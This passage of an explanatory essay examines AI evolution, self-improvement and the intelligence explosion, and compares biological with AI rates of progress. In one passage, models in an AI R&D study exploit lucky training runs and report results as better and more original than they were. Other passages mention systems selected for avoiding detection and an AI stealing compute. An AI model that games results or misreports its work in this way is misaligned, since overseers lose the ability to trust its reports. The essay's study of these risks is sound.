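Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make the disagreement more concrete. They want regulators to check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances of itself
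- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification
- some versions do better than others, for instance in the market or at avoiding detection
- it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers

The second, third and fourth are Lewontin's conditions in modern form. The first and last help to show whether people still control reproduction. A regulator could then ask whether any particular system can become a lineage.

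### Twenty agents in a simulated market

There has been little experimental evidence on any of this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides some, from experiments in which populations of 20 AI agents evolved. All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

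The agents started with 1,000 units of an imaginary currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude wrote a variation of that agent's prompt for the replacement. The agents had no memory and no information about the payment rules, so they could not plan around them.

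Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, without payments. In each round of the neutral condition, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
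| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed because long answers lost money, although being wrong was not itself rewarded. A wrong answer of 60 tokens made a profit of 40, while a correct one of 400 tokens lost 300. Agents that worked through the problem step by step were more accurate but wrote more, so selection against long answers also selected against correct ones. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Prompts in this market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market told the agent to double-check its calculations.

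In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, possibly because Claude tends to improve prompts when it rewrites them. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out such a tendency, which could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. Accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The collapse in the other market is better evidence of selection, because any such tendency would have worked against it.

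The experiment can't show that AI systems would start to evolve by themselves. The experimenters decided which agents died and which had offspring, the agents never copied themselves, and the underlying model stayed the same. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their design as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". They tested only one model on one kind of task, and their agents did not trade or communicate.

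In the terms of the earlier debate, this was a breeder setting, yet selection still produced a trait that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection by people need not produce bad traits, but they also mention that potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous varieties, so this result would probably not surprise them. Real customers would also stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater where nobody checks the answers. But the experiment only produced agents that give short, careless answers, and nothing like an agent that seeks power or resists being switched off.

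### One superintelligence without competitors

Hendrycks and his critics mostly discuss worlds with many AI systems. If one superintelligence prevented any rival from arising, selection would have no population of AI systems to act on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw advantages in ending such competition. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores scenarios in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. In some circumstances, he argues, nothing could prevent this except worldwide coordination to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which forms of life reproduce most. The simulated markets are a small example of how much such a rule can matter, since the same model became careful under one rule and careless under the other.

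A global rule would need an enforcer, because anyone who ignored it could gain an advantage. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the top level. Such an agency could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, though Bostrom stresses that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A superintelligence without rivals would be a singleton, and so would an effective world government.

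Selection could start again inside the superintelligence. On the DeepMind definition, it might consist of millions of copies. If the copies began to differ, and some obtained more computing power to copy themselves, those copies would evolve at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do in a body. To prevent this, the superintelligence would have to keep its copies alike or police them. This would be easier for it than for an animal because digital copying is so accurate.

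Boudry and Friederich think a superintelligence would have little reason to submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its own improvements. This is plausible for a superintelligence with no competitors, because there would then be no selection among AI systems. If there were several rivals, each might plan its own successors, but none would plan which of them prevailed, so intelligence alone would not end selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, suggests that a form of evolution may emerge even among AI systems that design their descendants, because some will be better than others at designing and spreading them.

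Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence outside evolution would eventually stop acting. His example is an AI that solves a sliding puzzle and has a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome. The score is 100 − *n* when the puzzle is solved and −*n* when it isn't, where *n* is the number of steps taken so far. A puzzle that takes two steps can therefore score at most 98. If the AI can rewrite the formula so that every outcome scores infinity, it does so and never moves another piece, because no solution can score higher.

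Menezes thinks every designed superintelligence would eventually do the same, because by definition it could defeat any safeguard people put in its way. Evolved AI would be different, because systems that stopped acting would leave no descendants and active ones would replace them. He allows one exception, in which a designed superintelligence starts an evolutionary process before it learns how to change its own formula. Better safeguards would make this more likely by giving the superintelligence more time, so he concludes that they make it more dangerous. He cautions that conscious beings might behave in ways that no utility function can explain.

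The argument is weakest at the point where the AI chooses whether to rewrite its formula, because it still has the old one. Under the old formula, rewriting in one step and leaving the puzzle unsolved scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. An AI that judged its options by that formula would solve the puzzle, just as someone who wants to protect a forest would not take a pill that made them content to see it cut down. The AI would choose to rewrite only if it wanted a high number regardless of what the number measured. Some AI systems might be like that, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require it.

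A superhuman system also might not be able to defeat every safeguard, since it could outperform large teams of experts and still fail at some tasks. If some designs did become inert, their developers would presumably discard them, try others, and keep using the ones that worked. Selective breeding of this kind doesn't require AI systems to compete in the wild.

So Menezes has not shown that a superintelligence needs Darwinian evolution to remain active. A single designed one could keep working and improving itself for a very long time without parents, offspring or rivals. Bacteria and finches would keep evolving around it unless it interfered. Boudry and Friederich speculate that it might interfere by controlling births and deaths among wild animals, as people already do among livestock. In that case superintelligence would end much of Darwinian evolution on Earth, and it would be odd to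 call it the next stage of that process.

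## From evolved minds to minds that design minds

Some people who call superintelligence a new stage mean that it would change how minds come into being. Brains came from evolution, which has no foresight, whereas a superintelligence could design the next mind on purpose. Unlike natural selection, this doesn't require AI systems to have offspring or rivals, so doubts about whether they evolve don't count against the claim.

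### Yudkowsky's sequence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in his June 2008 essay *Optimization and the Singularity*. He starts from optimization, by which he means the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. A later version of the essay, Read the Sequences' *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates this with a car. Assembling the car's parts at random would almost never produce something that could drive, so its designer must have searched the possible arrangements very effectively.

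Natural selection also optimizes in this sense, since it finds eyes and wings, which chance alone would practically never produce. But it is slow, because it can only try variations on what already exists. Most of what it finds leaves the search itself unchanged. A sharper eye helps a hawk survive but doesn't help selection find the next improvement. Sex is an exception, because it can combine useful mutations from different parents.

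Brains can search for solutions without physically trying each one. An engineer, for example, can reject a bridge design on paper. People also keep what earlier generations discovered, so technology accumulates much faster than genes change. But the brains that do this work have hardly changed. A physicist today has a computer and knows far more than Newton did, but has neurons no faster than his.

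Yudkowsky thinks AI would remove this limit. People designed its programs, training methods and hardware, so an AI that was good enough at design could improve them, thereby becoming even better at design, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would begin.

The contrast with human history is less sharp than it sounds, because writing and computers already help people think, and people have used computers to design better computers. Today's AI models similarly help researchers build and train the next models, rather than rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky's argument is about what would happen once AI did most of that work.

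The shift from evolved minds to minds that design minds would not be a major transition under Herron's definition, because it creates no new evolutionary individual. It is closer to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original idea that evolution works differently after a transition, except that here the change is in how minds are produced.

### Returns on reinvested cognitive work

Self-improvement doesn't have to keep accelerating, because each improvement may help only a little with the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI can achieve after putting mental work into improving itself.

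Suppose an AI's first round of work on its own design raises its ability by 10 points on some scale, and each round's gain makes possible another gain *k* times as large. The total gain depends heavily on *k*:

| Return (*k*) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

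If *k* stays below one, the total cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 20 points when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. If *k* stays above one, the total grows without limit. But *k* could start above one and fall below it as the AI used up the easy improvements, and rapid growth would then level off.

Yudkowsky takes *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

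The return therefore determines whether growth continues, and the delay between rounds determines how fast. An AI might improve software within hours, but training a new model can take months and building a chip factory takes years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with similar quantities: how much a better AI helps research, how long the benefit takes to arrive, and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

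Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below one because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work produce a gain of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, then reinvesting that gain adds less than 0.01. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above one.

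Yudkowsky's evidence for an intelligence explosion includes human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he argues that better minds did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. The comparison also only shows how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers may find different things difficult.

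Economists have since made the question more precise. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. They ask how much faster researchers find new improvements when efficiency is already 1 percent higher. If they find them more than 1 percent faster, with the same number of people and the same computing power, progress accelerates on its own.

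For example, suppose efficiency grows by 10 percent a year at first and eventually quadruples. By then, growth will have slowed to 5 percent a year if the answer is 0.5 percent, stayed at 10 percent if it is exactly 1 percent, and risen to 20 percent if it is 1.5 percent. This test is stricter than the one in the table, where any constant return above one is enough for exponential growth. Below the threshold, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls.

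With the value of 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 20 years. No physical system can reach that, so a shortage, perhaps of electricity or data, would slow growth first. The formula can still describe a period of very rapid improvement before then.

The kind of improvement AI makes also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates running AI with less computing power from extending the kinds of work it can do. If an AI system that does research needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many copies on the same machines. If the system learns to do tasks that only people could do before, the company depends less on people, but it must spread the same computing power over more tasks. In the paper's model, new abilities alone cannot keep progress accelerating.

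### Earlier changes in how minds work

How fast AI would improve itself is a separate question from whether the result would be a new kind of mind. Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein offer a way to approach the second question in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They classify nervous systems by control flow, meaning how information moves through them on its way from the senses to action, and identify five types:

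1. Decentralized: a hydra has a net of nerve cells but no brain, and each part of its body responds mostly to nearby signals.
2. Centralized: a flatworm has a brain that collects information from the senses and sends out commands, mostly in one direction.
3. Recurrent: in an insect's brain, results feed back into earlier steps. Information can stay active for a while, so the insect can connect events that happen at different times.
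4. Laminated: vertebrates have several such loops that run in parallel and interact, and learning can change which of them handles a task.
5. Reflective: humans can form an idea of how they are going about a task and use it to change their approach.

A new type of control flow need not bring any new ability at first. A recurrent network can do the work of a larger one-way network by using the same cells repeatedly, so natural selection could have favored it simply because it saved energy. New kinds of memory and learning could then evolve later. Barron, Halina and Klein consider a transition major because of what it allows to evolve afterwards. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* also extends the theory of major transitions to cognition without requiring each transition to produce a new evolutionary individual.

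Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur, gives a different list in *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023). His five breakthroughs are steering towards food and away from danger, learning by trial and error, imagining events before they happen, understanding other minds, and speaking. He suggests that artificial superintelligence would be the sixth, because intelligence would move to a digital medium and no longer have to fit inside a skull.

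Bennett's list is easier to follow, but it consists of abilities, and Barron, Halina and Klein see two problems with such lists. People tend to choose the abilities that impress them, especially those that make humans special. And if an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it without a major transition. Bennett's sixth breakthrough has a further problem, since a brain copied exactly into a computer would be in a new medium but have the same control flow.

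Barron, Halina and Klein took the term "reflection" from computer science, where it means a program's ability to read and change its own code. They point out that ordinary computers already allow this, although few programs do it. An AI that rewrote itself would therefore not be a sixth type.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that brains can't redesign themselves, because the two accounts concern different levels. A child who learns long division changes the order in which they take certain mental steps, which is reflection in Barron, Halina and Klein's sense, but doesn't change the rules by which their neurons learn. An AI might be able to change both the order of its steps and the rules by which it learns.

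Judged by control flow, then, a superintelligence would probably be an extension of an existing architecture. It could still be as important as anything on the list for what it made possible later, because it could change its own lower levels, while every earlier type of brain had to wait for natural selection to change them.

### Four paths and seven bottlenecks

Whether a superintelligence would have a new architecture also depends on how people or AI systems developed it. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time.

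The simplest route is to keep scaling up. Over the past decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Better algorithms have also roughly tripled what a given amount of computing power can do each year. Together these gains multiply effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would bring a ten-billion-fold increase, enough to replace each copy of an AI running today with more copies than there are people. If millions of human-level systems working at high speed count as a superintelligence, building one would require no new architecture.

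A second possibility is a change of paradigm, such as hardware that works more like neurons or a completely new way of training AI. This path is the most likely to lead to a new kind of mind and the hardest to forecast.

Superintelligence could also emerge from groups of AI agents, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Such groups might have advantages over human organizations. For example, an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee, so a company would need fewer layers of management.

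The remaining path is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three kinds by analogy with human evolution. In the genetic kind, AI improves its own code and the designs of its chips. In the memetic or cultural kind, it produces proofs, tools and other material that later systems learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. In the cooperative kind, AI systems save resources by specializing, and the group can use those resources to add members and specialize further. Human genes change slowly, so people have recently become more capable mainly through culture and cooperation, but AI could improve in all three ways. This is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's contrast between brains and AI.

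Seven bottlenecks could slow or stop progress along these paths:

- developers may run out of good training data
- the demand for money, chips and energy may grow too fast
- neural networks may not be enough, even for human-level AI
- research may become harder once the easy discoveries are gone
- AI that learned from human concepts may be unable to form new ones
- nobody may be able to evaluate general intelligence above the human level
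- governments or companies may deliberately slow development

Genewein and colleagues suggest a possible remedy for nearly every one of these problems. For example, AI could generate its own training data in simulations, and better AI could make up for research getting harder. They leave open whether the problems or the remedies will have the stronger effect.

The evaluation problem is most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. The rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero had won, but no comparable rule determines whether an AI has designed a more intelligent successor. If the AI can't distinguish real improvements from apparent ones, it may keep the wrong changes.

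### AI as an AI researcher

Two studies from October 2026 tested how much AI research current systems can do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They also published an example task, not used in the test, in which a model must select the best training text for a small language model from a large, messy collection of web pages in nine languages.

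The model under test described each experiment to a second AI rather than writing the code itself. The second AI, which was the same in every run, carried out the experiment and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

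The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, though the uncertainty is large (the 95 percent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing on average to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, kept doubling about every 15 months throughout.

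In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a much less impressive result from the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave 3,000 hours of computing each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

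Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, after the researchers excluded gains that broke the task's rules and adjusted for slower training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky variation, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports made the results look better and more original than they were. This is a small-scale example of the evaluation problem, because people had to check the work to learn that it had mostly failed.

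The studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their models the problem, a quick and reliable score, and another AI to do the programming. Epoch's models also had a score to improve, but they had to find an original idea and do everything else themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that most tests cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

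The human standards were different too. The TasteVal experts had the same limited budget as the models, whereas Epoch's standard was a published technique, one success from among many research projects, most of which presumably led to nothing as good. A typical AI researcher with one attempt might also have failed to match it.

Originality is another part of the explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The better submissions mostly combined known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so TasteVal did not require the kind of invention that Epoch asked for.

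Epoch also had to use somewhat older models, because the training data of newer ones probably included the technique. Two newer models it tested did not fully solve the task either, which suggests that carrying out an idea is still difficult for a model even when the idea was in its training data. But Epoch's result comes from a single task.

Neither study tested whether AI can decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests one part of this skill by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

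AI can speed up research even when people still do part of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people worked with AI to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached in eight hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

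Cunningham and colleagues measure AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. They estimate that for acceleration to be self-sustaining, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They also estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared. Over eight points, a 9 percent gain per point would double research productivity, and a 15 percent gain would triple it. On this rough calculation, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the effect of each point seems to be growing.

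Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the estimate leaves out improvements in how experiments are chosen. If they add their own trend and assume AI runs the whole laboratory, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take up more than about 30 percent of spending. So the result depends mostly on full automation, which Epoch's study suggests is still some way off.

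### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky's explosion takes place inside one AI or one project. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with him in 2008 on a blog they shared, doubts that a single project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. He then asked what would persuade them to invest.

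Hanson compared it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. Many of his ideas were excellent, but his laboratory did not take over the computer industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

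In 2013 Yudkowsky described a similar view, which he attributed to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, one AI contributes very little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. AI improves mainly because the whole world works on it, and this doesn't change when AI reaches human level. Growth could still become very fast, but it would speed up everywhere, and people would have some time to react.

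Yudkowsky answers that during all past economic growth, people could not put any of the gains back into their brains. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed without making their neurons faster. Engelbart's mouse helped his team, but it didn't make them more intelligent. An AI could quickly reinvest its gains in its own intelligence by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

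The evidence so far fits Hanson's picture better. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs. Computing power has grown because investors, chip makers and power companies have supplied more of it. Even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose argument is about AI systems that can do the research without people. A company with a million AI researchers could produce thousands of small insights itself, so Hanson's large community might run in a single data center. The company's lead would depend on how much it still needed from outside and how quickly its rivals could copy what it learned.

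If Hanson is right, AI systems could still design their successors, but the work would be spread over many companies, as chip design is today. His objection counts against the idea of a single superintelligence that outpaces everyone else, but much less against the claim that the process that produces minds would change.

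## Measuring biological evolution and AI progress on one scale

Yudkowsky contrasts slow natural selection with fast self-improvement. To say how much faster AI improves than brains evolved, we need a measure that works for both. Calendar years are the obvious choice, but biologists often count generations. We could also count the information each process adds or the computation it uses. Depending on the measure, AI can be improving four million times faster or only 14 times faster, even with the same fossils and the same AI tests.

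### Why evolution looks faster over short intervals

The paleontologist Philip Gingerich (2022) studied how fast the brains of human ancestors and their close relatives grew over evolutionary time in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*. He analyzed 14 earlier studies, both separately and combined, which together cover 233 fossils from the last 3.2 million years.

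One of them, which Kenneth Beals and co-authors published in 1984, covers 99 fossils and about 2.5 million years. In this series, the natural logarithm of brain volume rose by 0.454 per million years. A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm, so at this rate brain volume doubles in about 1.5 million years, or about 61,000 generations of 25 years each.

Gingerich also expresses rates in standard deviations per generation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ at any one time, and for human brain volume it is about 10 percent of the average. For the Beals series, he calculates a rate of about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation over the whole 2.5 million years, and 0.29 from one generation to the next, which is about 2,500 times as fast. If brains had kept growing at the faster rate, they would have doubled in 24 generations, or about 600 years.

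Nobody has measured the brains of successive generations of fossil hominins, so the faster rate is an extrapolation from longer intervals. It also varies a lot between studies, and another of the 14 gives only 0.03. But rates of this size are realistic, since the combined series gives 0.15, almost exactly the median of 814 rates that biologists have measured in living populations.

Both rates can be right because evolution often reverses. The finches on Daphne Major evolved larger beaks within one generation after the drought of 1977, but their beaks had shrunk again by 2005. A biologist who measured only the first change would report rapid evolution, while one who compared beaks from before the drought with those from 2005 would report almost none.

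How quickly the measured rate falls depends on how often change reverses. Suppose we make the interval 100 times as long:

- If brains grow steadily, the rate stays the same.
- If each generation's change is random, increases and decreases partly cancel. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of generations, so the rate falls to a tenth.
- If brains fluctuate around a fixed size, there is hardly any more net change than before, and the rate falls to a hundredth.

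In the combined series the rate falls to about one twenty-seventh, which is between the random case and the fixed one.

Differences between individuals make the short-term rates higher still. A fossil may come from someone with an unusually large brain for the time, so two skulls of nearly the same age can differ without any evolution. When Gingerich averaged the fossils within 100,000-year periods, the one-generation rate for the combined series fell from 0.15 to 0.009, and to 0.003 when he also smoothed the averages.

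In the averaged record, brain size grew unevenly. It changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. It has fallen slightly since. Someone who saw only a short part of this history might extrapolate rapid growth, no growth, or decline.

### Task length and model releases

AI researchers have only a few years of data. The best-known series comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models, mainly on software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than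 people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The measured rate depends on the interval here too, but probably for a different reason. Progress may have sped up. Reversals can't explain the difference, because the series includes only models that set a new record. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023.

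The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

To count AI progress in generations, we could define a generation as the interval between releases. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. The 95 percent confidence interval for the newer model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one release may have brought several doublings or hardly any improvement. If two and a half months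 between releases is typical, a doubling time of 131 days is 1.7 releases.

| Unit of time | Brain volume doubles (long-term rate) | Brain volume doubles (one-generation rate) | AI time horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years or days | 1.5 million years | 600 years | 131 days |
| Generations or releases | 61,000 | 24 | 1.7 |

AI progress is about four million times as fast as biological evolution when measured by the long-term rate and calendar time, but 14 times as fast when measured by the one-generation rate and releases. Neither number is more correct. The long-term rate averages over more than a million years in which brains hardly grew, and nobody knows whether AI progress will include such pauses. The one-generation rate covers a more comparable number of steps, but it includes many changes that later generations reversed.

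### Doublings of what?

The table also compares a doubling of brain volume with a doubling of task length as if they were equal improvements, but there is no reason to think they are. Elephants have larger brains than people, and a brain twice the size isn't twice as intelligent.

Doublings of task length don't all require the same amount of AI improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises much more steeply beyond 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

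Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has this problem. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Without such a unit, Lewis argues, we can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Other measures give different speeds. The efficiency with which the best models choose experiments has recently doubled about every three months, while the amount of stored digital data has doubled about every four years.

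METR's tasks may also be unrepresentative, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a very short interval, and Gingerich's results are a reason not to rely on one.

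There may be no good measurement for the newest models. METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest.

### How much information selection can add

Information might be a better common unit, because bits are the same in a genome and in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mention mathematical speed limits on evolution as one way to estimate the power of natural selection.

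The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed such a measure in 1961. Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful gene variant, and selection spreads it to the whole population. Picking out one possibility in 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no choices, so selection has added ten bits. But selection works only because some animals leave fewer offspring than others, and a population can sustain only so much of this per generation. Kimura estimated that evolution adds about 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 99,600 generations of the Beals series, that is about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes.

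Robert Worden reached a similar result in 1995. He argued that selection can add at most a few bits per generation to the whole organism, and only a small fraction of a bit to any one part of it. By his calculation, the genetic design of the human brain differs from that of the chimpanzee brain by at most about 5 kilobytes.

The physicist David MacKay showed that sex can raise the limit greatly. In his model, each site in a genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If the population starts with random genomes of 10,000 sites, about 5,000 sites in each genome are good.

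If the animals reproduce by cloning, each surviving line passes one yes-or-no test per generation, which can add at most one bit. A perfect genome requires 10,000 bits, so evolving one takes at least about 10,000 generations.

With sex, evolution can be much faster. The number of good sites varies between animals, with a standard deviation of √10,000 ÷ 2 = 50. The fitter half of a population is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors have about 40 more good sites than the average animal. Clones can also make this gain at first, but soon they all descend from a few ancestors and have to wait for new mutations to improve further. Sex mixes the survivors' genes, so some offspring inherit good sites from both parents and selection again has large differences to act on. MacKay's equations give a nearly perfect genome after about 250 generations, which is 40 bits per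 generation.

MacKay's limit rises with the square root of the number of sites. For 100 million sites it would be about 4,000 bits per generation. Such a genome would gain about 12.5 megabytes in about 25,000 generations, a quarter of the Beals series, and would then be nearly perfect. Kimura's estimate allows only 3.6 kilobytes for the whole series. The true figure is probably much lower than MacKay's limit, because his model assumes that every site contributes to fitness independently. In real genomes, a gene useful in one combination can be harmful in another.

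By any of these estimates, AI training seems to take in information much faster than evolution. Language models learn by predicting the next token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each token can supply at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. Three pages of text could supply as many bits as evolution could gain in 2.5 million years by Kimura's estimate.

This comparison is unfair to brains, however. Much of the information in a text is about its wording, and learning that may not make a model more capable. More importantly, Kimura counted only what selection adds to genes. A child also takes in a great deal through its eyes and ears, and the 3.6 kilobytes include none of that. If we count what AI learns from text, we should arguably count what people learn too.

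### The computation evolution used

Forecasters have also compared the two processes by computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of the estimates, the evolution anchor, assumed that training would need as much computation as all animal nervous systems had performed since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave this a weight of 10 percent and treated it as close to an upper limit. Another estimate, the lifetime anchor, assumed only the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (32 years), that is 10²⁴ operations.

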